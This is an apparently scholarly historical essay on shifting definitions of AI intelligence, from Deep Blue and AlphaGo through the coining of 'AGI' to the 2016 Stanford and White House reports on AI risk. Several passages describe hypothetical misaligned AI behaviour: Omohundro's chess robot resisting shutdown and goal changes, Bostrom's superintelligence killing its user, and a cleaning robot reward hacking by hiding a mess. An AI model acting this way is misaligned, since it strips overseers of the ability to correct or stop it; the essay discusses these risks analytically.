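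Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, said that it was "not an artificial intelligence project in any way". IBM had good reason to agree, because it could take credit for beating the human champion and still present the machine as a tool. Marketing analysts valued the publicity at about $150 million, and the head of the team said the victory showed "what technology can do for man".

### Was it fair to drop chess?

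Hofstadter had given up on chess more than a year earlier. In February 1996 Deep Blue won the opening game of a previous match, which Kasparov went on to win. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," Hofstadter said in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a syndicated New York Times report. He said a computer could bypass deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. (Ensmenger places the remark after the 1997 match, but a single lost game had been enough.)

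In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap. He also rejected the argument that the machine was stupid because it searched "blindly". He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that aren't intelligent, and that a single brain cell looks just as blind.

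McDermott still thought Deep Blue was at most a little bit intelligent, because it was so narrow. It couldn't recognise a chess piece or hold a conversation about the game it had just won. This is a much better reason to doubt a machine's intelligence than "it only calculates", which would rule out every possible computer. A later machine could overcome narrowness, and anyone could check whether it had.

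The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly geneticists use in experiments. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a review in *Science*, John McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time "breeding racing Drosophila". Programmers had dropped techniques that people rely on, such as ignoring unpromising moves, because raw computing power won more games. Chess programs also considered the position only as a whole, whereas people often analyse parts of the board separately. He argued that on a board 32 squares wide, people would play almost as well as usual, but existing programs could not search deeply.

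In a draft written eight years before Deep Blue's win, McCarthy (1989) had already complained that chess programming was turning into a sport and a business, so he can't have invented this criticism to explain away Deep Blue. He still wanted chess tournaments, but with strict limits on computing power, so that programmers would need better ideas to win.

Raising the bar was justified here. The old test assumed that any machine good enough at chess must be able to think about other things, and Deep Blue refuted that assumption. Ernest Davis noted in his *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match, that the machine couldn't even answer "What is checkmate?", and he considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved. Under the 1979 test, Deep Blue's victory in May 1997 would have meant that general AI had arrived.

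Some of the replacement tests were less impressive. Saletan found commentators saying that computers couldn't be intelligent without emotions, self-consciousness or a sense of humour. *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* makes the opposite complaint, that people are shrinking the idea of intelligence to fit what machines can do. It argues that game programs have reduced "play" to making legal moves in order to win. That may describe how some engineers talk, but the public reacted to Deep Blue by adding requirements for intelligence.

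### AlphaGo and the next test

Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked in the same 1996 report what "the new arbitrary measure" would be. He suggested Go, or filling in a tax form without getting an audit. Go was the more popular choice. A position can offer up to 361 moves, against about 40 in chess, so a program can't search them all to any useful depth. McCarthy thought a Go program would have to divide the board into parts, and nobody knew how to make computers do that well. In 2011, according to Ensmenger, the best programs still played only at the level of an advanced amateur.

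In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. It relied on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on large sets of numbers adjusted during training. One network learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another learned to estimate which player was likely to win from a given position. AlphaGo used the first to choose which moves to examine and the second to help evaluate the positions they led to, so it needed to examine far fewer positions than Deep Blue.

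AlphaGo's approach was much closer to the selective program Shannon had preferred, except that nobody had written the rules for selecting moves. The objection that the machine won by brute force no longer applied very well, but McDermott's objection still did, because AlphaGo played only Go.

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used a single learning procedure to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting from little more than the rules. AlphaZero was much better evidence of where AI was heading than Deep Blue, but match results alone can't distinguish the two. That is a reason to drop game victories as a test, and also a reason to look carefully at how a machine won before dismissing it.

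### Hofstadter's moving line

After Hofstadter gave up chess as a test of intelligence, he still reserved music and literature for humans. He said in the 1996 report that they needed a soul, and that if a computer produced either at an artistic level, "I would feel this is a terrible thing." So he did fear machines doing the things he still thought required a mind like ours.

The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), which quotes a profile of Hofstadter by James Somers, describes how he drifted away from mainstream AI. He wanted to know how people think, while the field focused on making machines perform by any available means. In another excerpt from the profile, Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he says, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?", because its victory told him nothing about how Kasparov saw the board.

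By 2023 language models were writing fluent prose and verse, and Hofstadter said publicly that AI terrified him. He said in an interview that he had always thought machines could rival human intelligence in principle, but that the prospect had seemed too far away to worry about. He counted the defeats of Kasparov and of top Go players among the events that had begun to change his mind.

When Hofstadter moved the line for real intelligence from chess to music, he also moved the point at which he would become alarmed. This is the best evidence from chess that shifting definitions delayed concern about AI. But if he had left the line at chess, he would have been alarmed in 1997 by a machine that couldn't physically move the pieces. He could have learned from being wrong about chess to be less confident that music and literature require general intelligence.

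Hofstadter's own explanation in 2023 was mainly that he had made a mistaken forecast, which people can do under any definition of intelligence. He may also have remembered his earlier views as simpler than they were. In 1996 he called Deep Blue's win "a watershed event" but said it had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent.

### Looking for a neglected risk

Accepting Deep Blue as intelligent made the columnist Charles Krauthammer afraid of AI, though he didn't think the danger was close. In the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), he argued that the computer had passed a Turing test for chess because its play in the second game looked human. If enough calculation could turn into something like intuition, he saw no reason why silicon shouldn't eventually produce consciousness and free will. But he thought general intelligence might take decades, and self-awareness perhaps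 a few centuries more.

Krauthammer's strongest evidence was a remark by Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, who had said of its moves that "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did". Wiener had worried about the same problem, which would matter just as much in a machine that nobody considered intelligent. Six years later, a HeraldNet column expressed "some relief" that top players were keeping up with chess computers, but chess results are a poor guide to danger, whether they frighten people or reassure them.

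Saletan did find a Los Angeles Times editorial that took comfort in the line between human and machine intelligence. It asked whether Deep Blue could get a joke or contemplate justice, and declared checkmate because the answer was no. Saletan replied that nobody wins a promotion by contemplating justice. He added that telephone operators were more intelligent than computers, but AT&T had still used computers to help eliminate 85 percent of their jobs. His reply is good, but the editorial hardly shows that chess made anyone overlook automation.

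On the four conditions for delay, people clearly moved a boundary, but there is little sign that they used the move to discount a risk others had stated. The philosopher John Searle and Saffo, both quoted in the 1996 report, come closest. Searle called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk" and the worry about machines overtaking people "crazy". Saffo said people who feared machines didn't need to lose any sleep "just yet". But they were answering a general unease, not a specific warning like Wiener's, and they were right that a chess computer wasn't going to hurt anyone.

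The evidence for the later conditions is no stronger. Hofstadter came to accept a risk he had thought remote, but he did so after language models appeared, not after anyone restored chess as a test. Rejecting the boundary also did not reliably produce concern. In 1996 Simon readily said that Deep Blue was thinking, but he drew a conclusion about how people and computers solve problems. AlphaGo is a better place to look for delay, because official reports later in 2016 had to set out which AI risks governments should plan for.

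## How general AI was separated from the rest of the field, 1980 to 2008

Those reports divided AI into narrow and general, but the founders of the field used neither term. Their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop aimed at machines that would use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. General intelligence was the field's goal. Half a century later, most AI researchers had much more limited goals, and the few who kept the original one had to find a new name for it.

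### Strong and weak AI

The earlier terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" caused a lot of confusion because they sounded like levels of ability but weren't. The philosopher John Searle introduced them in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Weak AI meant using computers as tools for studying the mind. Strong AI was the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind and understands things, which Searle thought was false.

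Searle asked readers to imagine a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the symbols, copies out the ones the rules prescribe, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. The person still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer doesn't either, because it also only matches symbols by rule. Some critics replied that the whole system of person, room and rulebook understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese.

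The argument takes for granted that the machine behaves perfectly, so it offers no comfort about what computers might do.

Around 2002 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using "strong AI" for roughly what people now call AGI. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, says he disliked this because Searle had already given the term a different meaning, and because its opposite, "weak", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built systems like Deep Blue. Kurzweil avoided the insult by contrasting strong AI with "narrow AI", as he did in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He listed narrow systems at length, in medicine, finance and the military, to show that AI had quietly succeeded and was progressing toward the strong kind.

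### The retreat from the name "AI"

By then much of the field had stopped calling itself AI. The usual explanation is two "winters", one in the 1970s and one from the late 1980s, when funders lost patience with broken promises. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the first winter is a myth.

The story of the first AI winter starts with a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. A British research council had commissioned him to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory in Edinburgh. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of computer models of the brain, but objected to work that claimed to join the two into a general science of machine intelligence. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, much faster than membership of its parent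 society. This growth suggests that the report did not start a worldwide collapse. Haigh suspects that the slowdown hurt a few famous laboratories whose members later wrote the memoirs.

At a conference panel in 1984, in the middle of the expert systems boom, Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the big projects fail, the money disappears and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that this is more or less what happened in the second AI winter. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. The damage reached universities too, because a commercial bust in AI also affects research funding, as Senator points out in *Implications for AI Research*.

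In the 1990s companies sold the technique behind expert systems under a new name, "business logic". Neural networks, which the leading AI textbooks had dropped by the early 1980s, came back as machine learning, and until recently their developers seldom called them AI. Haigh gives two reasons for this in *Between the Booms*. The AI winter had stigmatised the name, so some researchers avoided it because it would cost them money. Neural network researchers also felt out of place in AI societies run by people who preferred logic and symbols. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists onto its programme committee and found that few were interested.

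Giving up the aim was separate from avoiding the name, though the two happened together. In 1991 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that "nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more" and that researchers had retreated into specialised subproblems.

Haigh explains this by treating AI as a brand in his lecture *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*. A brand can cover things that have little in common, and Haigh, who doesn't mean the term as an insult, writes on his *AI History Project* page that there is "very little technical continuity" in what people have called AI since the 1950s. Whether work counted as AI depended more on who did it and who funded it than on how it worked. Speech recognition counted as AI when the Pentagon's research agency funded it in the 1970s, but the IBM group that made it work didn't think of its research as AI.

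The label "artificial intelligence" also let researchers present small projects as steps towards a grand goal. This helped them while the goal impressed funders, but became a liability once it embarrassed them. A researcher who dropped the label in 1992 could ask for money to build a system that read postcodes or transcribed speech, and promise nothing more. This protected both funding and credibility, but it left the grand goal without researchers who claimed to be pursuing it.

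### A term from a paper about war

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" came from outside the field of AI. Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, used the term while warning about arms races in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology.

Gubrud defined advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. He added that they "do not have to be 'conscious'". His criterion was whether they could replace people in running a mine, analysing intelligence or planning a battle, so his definition avoids Searle's question.

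Gubrud argued that people have always limited war. During the Cold War even frightened and motivated engineers got tired, made mistakes and went home, and people resist being "herded into senseless wars". Machines that could do all of their work would remove that limit. A fully automated arms industry could also build more of itself, so its output would grow exponentially. A country that fell one doubling behind would have half its rival's forces, so both sides would have strong reasons to start early and strike first. Gubrud mentioned that machines might escape human control, but he was more afraid of hostile states having powerful machines. He recommended arms control, beginning with a treaty against weapons in space.

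The warning had no known effect on AI research, and stigma can't explain why. Gubrud was writing for people interested in nanotechnology and security. Goertzel, who made the term famous, had been using it for some years before he learned of the paper.

### Goertzel's group and what it gained

Ben Goertzel had wanted to build thinking machines since he was a teenager. In Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, an interview, he says that he took a doctorate in mathematics because academic AI had so little to do with what he privately called "real AI". Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject with *Real AI* as the provisional title. Goertzel knew this would annoy people, since narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence".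 Goertzel wasn't very excited by it but had nothing better. (He remembers the book as appearing in 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* connects the term's popularity to 2007, the year printed in the book.)

Goertzel openly tells Muehlhauser that a main goal was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other people's. This closely fits Gieryn's account of boundary-work. Goertzel's group set itself apart by claiming an aim that the rest of the field had found too damaging to keep. In 2006 he and Bruce Klein, a futurist mainly interested in human immortality, held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, and paid for most of it themselves. Goertzel says he realised there that many AI researchers had been "secretly harboring AGI interests" and keeping quiet to protect their reputations. The first full AGI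 conference followed in Memphis in 2008.

He told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that in earlier years, if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". Two articles offer some support for this. In *A.I. Gone Awry*, the computer scientist Peter Kassan responded to the launch of a company that hoped to reach human-level AI by copying the brain, and called the whole quest futile. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's most respected figures, favoured pursuing human-level AI but still titled a 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*

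Still, this recollection comes from Goertzel, whose standing benefits from stories of early rejection. Muehlhauser reminds him that Nilsson and John McCarthy had written openly about human-level AI. Goertzel (2007) himself observed that mainstream AI conferences had been holding workshops on human-level intelligence, and he attributed the shortage of research mainly to its difficulty. By the mid-2000s, an eminent professor could evidently discuss the subject without disgrace, though a graduate student looking for a job may have had a harder time.

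### Seventy definitions and a formula

If the group was going to claim general intelligence as its subject, it helped to be able to say what that was. Legg and Marcus Hutter, who had a chapter in Goertzel's book, collected more than seventy definitions from reference works, psychologists and AI researchers. Some were nearly empty, such as the psychologist Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. From the features that kept recurring, Legg and Hutter distilled their own, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they turned it into a formula:

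Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent, π, is any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a board game. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the expected total reward is never more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so the simplest environments count most. Υ(π), the agent's intelligence, is the weighted sum of its expected total rewards across all environments in E.

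Suppose there are only two environments, a guessing game whose shortest program is 3 bits long and a board game whose shortest program is 5 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist earns 0.1 in the guessing game and a perfect 1 in the board game, so it scores 0.1/8 + 1/32, or about 0.044. A generalist earns 0.5 in each and scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/32, or about 0.078, so it ranks as more intelligent.

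But the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in command for board games, the board game might take 3 bits and the guessing game 5. The specialist now scores about 0.128 and the generalist still scores 0.078, though neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter knew of this problem and suggested using a very simple language. In 2015, however, Hutter and Jan Leike proved that the measure is entirely subjective, because a suitable choice of language can thoroughly rearrange the ranking.

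No one can calculate a real machine's exact score either, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case, though approximations are possible. Even an exact score wouldn't have settled where narrow AI ends, because the formula gives every agent a score, including a pocket calculator, and doesn't specify the score at which general intelligence begins.

Somebody has to choose that point, and the choice depends on what they care about. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that every definition of AGI depends on values in this way, because calling something intelligent partly means approving of what it does. For example, Nilsson's 2005 article proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. That test is much easier to apply than Legg and Hutter's, but it ignores unpaid work. A machine could do well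 on one test and badly on the other. *Unsocial Intelligence* also warns against using a definition to settle a factual question, such as whether a machine needs humanlike processes to get humanlike results.

The formula is useful for thinking about danger because it separates how good an agent is at getting reward from whether the reward is worth getting, and it leaves out consciousness. Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis built on the formula and ended with a discussion of the risks of superintelligent machines.

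### Warnings in unusual company

Several of the early writers on AI danger were close to this group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, wrote a chapter for Goertzel's book. He called for research on "Friendly AI", machines that would stay good for people even while improving themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Existential Risks* (2002) in a journal for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. One of his examples resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but with a much more capable machine. A superintelligence is asked to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

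Steve Omohundro presented *The Basic AI Drives* at the Memphis conference in 2008. He argued that a sufficiently advanced system with almost any goal would find it useful to acquire resources, protect itself and prevent people from changing its goal. His example was a robot built to play chess. Being switched off would stop it from winning games, so it would have a reason to resist. Omohundro assumed the robot could reason about the world beyond the board, which Deep Blue could not do. The example shows that a narrow purpose doesn't keep a machine harmless once its abilities are broad.

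In the 2013 interview Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute, admitted that "Friendly AI" was a poor name, and Goertzel agreed that academics were unlikely to adopt it. But Goertzel thought the warnings went unheard mostly because the institute defined the problem too narrowly, talked too much to philosophers who already agreed with it, and had too few links to people who built things. These reasons have little to do with any line between narrow and general AI, although the warnings could plausibly have suffered from their association with general AI as well.

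The warnings received some attention. In 2008 and 2009 the president of the main American AI association convened a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. Most were sceptical about an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control, but they recommended more research on understanding and verifying complex systems. The standard university textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro in its 2010 edition.

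Believing in AGI did not necessarily make people afraid of it. Goertzel had no doubt that AGI was possible, but in 2010 he published a long post explaining why he didn't accept the Singularity Institute's "scary idea" that AGI without a proof of safety would almost certainly destroy humanity. He said he had never seen a proper argument for it. In 1964, Burck had found Newell and Simon similarly confident and unalarmed.

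### A boundary that still stands

Some scholars still place this literature outside serious research. *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), a conference paper by the artist and researcher Dejan Grba, associates writing on AGI and existential risk with science fiction, religious longing and "intellectual charlatanism". Grba posted the paper online again in February 2026. About half a year later, Musser reports, OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived.

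Grba argues that predictions about AGI and superintelligence can mean almost anything because nobody has a solid account of intelligence. He adds that they assume the mind is a kind of computer, which many biologists and philosophers dispute. He says researchers on existential risk favour hypothetical AI disasters over dangers for which there is plenty of data, and that they take money from a technology industry that benefits from making its products sound almighty. He also complains that Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* never explains how superintelligence would come about, and that a program built to pursue a fixed goal has no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate goal.

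The point about money is fair, and so is Grba's observation that the term "human values" hides a great deal of disagreement among humans. The technical objections are weaker. Bostrom's book does describe possible routes to superintelligence, in a full chapter, though readers may find them unconvincing. Omohundro claimed that power would be useful to a machine for other purposes, not that domination would be its ultimate purpose, and Arthur Samuel had already conceded in 1960 that machines form subsidiary intentions. A working version of Gubrud's automated arms industry would be just as dangerous even if the mind is not a computer. Grba himself finds it plausible that engineers will hand critical tasks to systems they can't properly control, and he thinks they are already doing so.

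Of the episodes here, Grba's paper comes closest to meeting the second condition for delay, because he uses a boundary as a reason to discount a stated risk. But his boundary is between science and speculation, and most of his argument would still hold if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI. The earlier episodes are further from meeting that condition. Researchers who relabelled their work as machine learning were trying to keep their grants, and nothing suggests that they had a warning in mind. Kurzweil and Goertzel both used "narrow AI" to argue that something bigger was coming.

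The condition about outcomes is partly met. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, leading figures in the neural network research that had gone by other names, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People well outside Goertzel's circle have therefore accepted the risk, although no such catastrophe has happened.

Whether they would have changed their minds sooner without the split depends on whether stigma kept away a hidden group of researchers who wanted to work on safety. Goertzel raised this possibility with Muehlhauser in 2013, having found researchers in 2006 who already wanted to work on AGI but were ashamed to admit it. If there was such a group, the subject lost years of research by capable people because of the separation. Goertzel didn't know of one, and Muehlhauser didn't name any.

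## The 2016 reports that set general AI aside as a policy concern

In autumn 2016, two expert groups used the distinction between narrow and general AI to decide which risks deserved attention. In September, a Stanford University panel reported that AI was no imminent threat to humankind. In October, a White House committee concluded that worries about superintelligent general AI should hardly affect current policy, because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. If the committee was correct, relying on this distinction would do no harm.

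### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The Stanford report grew out of the 2008–09 panel on AI's long-term future, which Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz convened as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The panel's members worked in three groups, on short-term disruption, long-term pace and control, and ethics and law, and then met for three days at Asilomar in California. According to Horvitz's 2016 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, they advised people to be ready for a jump in the competence of machine learning, which came within a few years, and saw a need to study how to specify and control what AI systems do. Horvitz wanted to repeat the exercise regularly, and in 2014 he launched the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford. Loss of control of AI systems was one of 18 topics in the memo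 that framed the project.

By then the subject was well known. In 2014 Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued that people might be unable to control a machine much smarter than they are. The physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote in a newspaper that creating AI might be the biggest event in human history and also the last. Elon Musk compared it to summoning a demon. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The letter was much milder than the headlines about it, and its signatories included Horvitz and the founders of DeepMind.

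Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, complained that critics were attacking the legitimacy of the debate about AI risk instead of the arguments. An American think tank had called Musk and Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Other critics attacked the plots of films in which machines turn on humanity, although nearly all the serious writers had rejected that story. They worried about a capable machine that is indifferent to people, as Wiener's bottle factory was to its owner's bankruptcy. Eden had helped edit a book on the subject and wanted people to take it seriously, but his complaint about films also applied to the Stanford report later that year.

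Vassilis Galanos, who studies the sociology of AI, objected to the people giving the warnings. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces the warnings from 2014 to 2018 and their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate and calls the prestigious commentators "expanding experts", people with undoubted authority in one field who extend it to another. In the talk *AI hype and experts*, Galanos (2019) also described Bostrom's book as resting on "suspicious data in terms of expertise".

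This is fair to Hawking and Musk, who were not AI researchers, but less fair to the warnings as a whole. One of Hawking's co-authors was Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook, and many people in the field signed the open letter. AI experts also took part in American policy in 2016, writing most of one report and advising on the other. Deciding who is qualified to speak is boundary-work too. It may be justified, as it was against the phrenologists, but it can't show that a warning is wrong. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos later examined how Geoffrey Hinton, an AI researcher speaking within his own field, became a prominent commentator on the same risk.

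### The Stanford panel's argument

A panel of 17 people, led by the computer scientist Peter Stone, wrote AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016). The project's standing committee had asked them to consider a typical North American city over the next 15 years and had excluded military uses. These limits ruled out Gubrud's automated arms race before the panel had distinguished narrow from general AI.

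The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, or was likely to soon. No "general purpose" AI existed. Each system did a particular job, and each new application took years of research and "unique construction". The panel therefore expected AI to arrive gradually, which would make it easier for society to adapt. It acknowledged that a small improvement could occasionally have dramatic results.

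In 2016, this was a reasonable argument that the danger wasn't imminent. Even AlphaGo, the most impressive system of that year, could only play Go. But the point about intentions has the same weakness as Arthur Samuel's reply to Wiener. The panel thought it unlikely that AI systems would soon "autonomously choose to inflict harm on people", yet a machine that pursues a badly stated goal can do harm without choosing to.

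The panel also made the much stronger claim that, unlike in the movies, no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". The panel gave no argument for this in the report's overview. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell wrote that, to his knowledge, serious AI researchers had never before publicly claimed that human-level or superhuman AI was impossible. He found it odd that they would do so during a period of very rapid progress, and compared them to cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

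A more charitable reading is that the panel meant only the robots in films. In that case the sentence is probably true, but it doesn't address Bostrom's argument, which doesn't depend on robots.

The stronger claim also fits badly with the panel's own definition of intelligence. The panel placed thermostats, calculators, animal brains and human brains on one spectrum, and wrote that a calculator and a brain differ in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality" rather than in kind. It also described the AI effect, writing of Deep Blue's win that "the frontier had moved". If generality comes in degrees, and machines had already overtaken people in speed, it's hard to see why they should never overtake people in generality. The panel needed to explain why progress would stop, and the difference between specialised and general systems doesn't explain it.

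The panel also agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general "would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and the risks differ between fields. The second reason is the better one, because American agencies already regulated medical devices, drones and financial trading separately, and a faulty diagnosis has little in common with a drone in the wrong airspace. But this arrangement works only while each system belongs to one field. If the same system could give medical advice, write software and trade shares, no agency would be responsible for the system as a whole.

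The panel urged governments at every level to acquire technical expertise, called for more spending on research into AI's social effects, and wanted to remove legal obstacles for outsiders who examine companies' systems. Its main concern about fear of AI was that it would lead to bad regulation or drive development underground, where safety research would be harder.

### The White House's argument

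The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016. Its staff had drawn on five public workshops and 161 written responses to a request for information.

The council defined general AI as a future system at least as capable as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". It saw a "broad chasm" between such a system and the narrow AI of the time. Researchers had tried for decades to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems but had made little progress, apparently because each narrow problem needed its own methods. The covering letter called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy".

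Most of this is a forecast, and mistaken forecasts could explain the delay without any role for definitions. But here the distinction between narrow and general AI helped produce the forecast. If a chasm separates the two, a program that wins at Go or labels photographs is no sign that general AI is getting closer. A footnote warned against inferring such progress from narrow successes, calling the inference "tempting but incorrect". The same footnote mentioned Herbert Simon's prediction about computer chess, which did not come true on time, so weariness with hype also played a part.

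The forecast was also more confident than the council's own evidence justified. The report cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, which was 24 years away. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast that it was very unlikely within 20 years.

Several of the written responses show where the reassurance came from. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, collected extracts from them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The AAAI blamed successes such as AlphaGo for a "false perception" that AI had general, human-level intelligence, and asked the government not to curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that people who feared rogue AI misunderstood what AI was, because they assumed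 that machines could become sentient. Both organisations had interests to protect. The AAAI's response resembles the National Academy's advice on Soviet spying, since in both cases a scientific body told the government that its members' research was not the source of the danger.

The distinction between narrow and general AI could also make people more worried. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that narrow AI had self-evident benefits and nobody should impede it, but that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". He wanted long-term work on the ethics of building general AI. Beltran accepted the same distinction as the AAAI but drew nearly the opposite conclusion, so the distinction doesn't determine how seriously people take the risk.

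In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, praised the council's report for "wisely" ignoring the idea that machines would supplant people, but regretted that it did not teach the public the difference between narrow and general AI. Bundy was right that people confuse the two. Before computers, every intelligent creature had some general intelligence, so people naturally assume that a machine that excels at Go could at least cope with driving a car. Bundy was also concerned about narrow AI. He criticised the council for leaving autonomous weapons to another report and for saying nothing about companies' collection of personal data, and he warned of a possible period of mass unemployment.

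### Would the policies have been the same?

The council wrote that the right policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. It argued that the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to address present problems of security, privacy and safety, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities. If that is true, the distinction between narrow and general AI made little difference to what governments should do in the near to medium term.

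For research, the council had a good case. Bostrom's institute at Oxford recommended four topics in its response:

- Scalable oversight is keeping a system's behaviour acceptable when people can check only a little of it.
- Interruptibility means that a system has no incentive to resist being stopped.
- Reward hacking is getting a reward in a way that defeats its purpose, and the aim is to prevent it.
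- Value learning is working out what people want without asking them directly.

Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, endorsed an overlapping list on the practical grounds that it would lead to better products. Customers would not want a cleaning robot that engaged in reward hacking by covering up a mess instead of cleaning it. The AAAI was sceptical about superintelligence but still wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering. It also asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them, a concern Wiener shared.

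This helps explain why MIRI, one of the organisations most worried about superintelligence, called the report "very promising". The government had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on long-term problems, which was most of what many worried people were asking for in 2016.

The council's claim applies less well to other policies. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines, argued that the council's low estimate of AI's impact had led to weak recommendations on openness. The council wanted transparency about how federally funded state and local systems made decisions, but Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, as it did with nuclear,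 chemical and biological weapons.

Part of Hibbard's case doesn't depend on general AI. His example of a company hiding wrongdoing in secret software was Volkswagen, which had cheated on emissions tests with ordinary code. But the case for a worldwide search for powerful AI systems does depend on expecting general AI. Such a search makes a great deal of sense if one system might soon do most of what people can do, but little if AI will remain a collection of separate tools.

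A government that expects general AI in 15 years should also spend much more on learning to control it than one that expects it in a century, even if both fund the same research topics. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 5 percent chance of general AI within 20 years, and that general AI would have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is 1 in 400, which would be a tiny risk of failure for a new phone but a very large risk of human extinction. Price's rule doesn't refute the council, which didn't propose to ignore the risk altogether, but the council's conclusion of "little impact on current policy" needed a much smaller probability than "very unlikely" suggests.

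The plan also relied on having plenty of warning. Barack Obama, then president, told *Wired* that it would be prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, their children or grandchildren would be able to "figure it out". The council had asked researchers for such benchmarks. Some suggested a robot that could do all routine housework as well as a person. Others suggested a single method for tasks that had previously needed several, or a program that could transfer what it learned on one task to many others.

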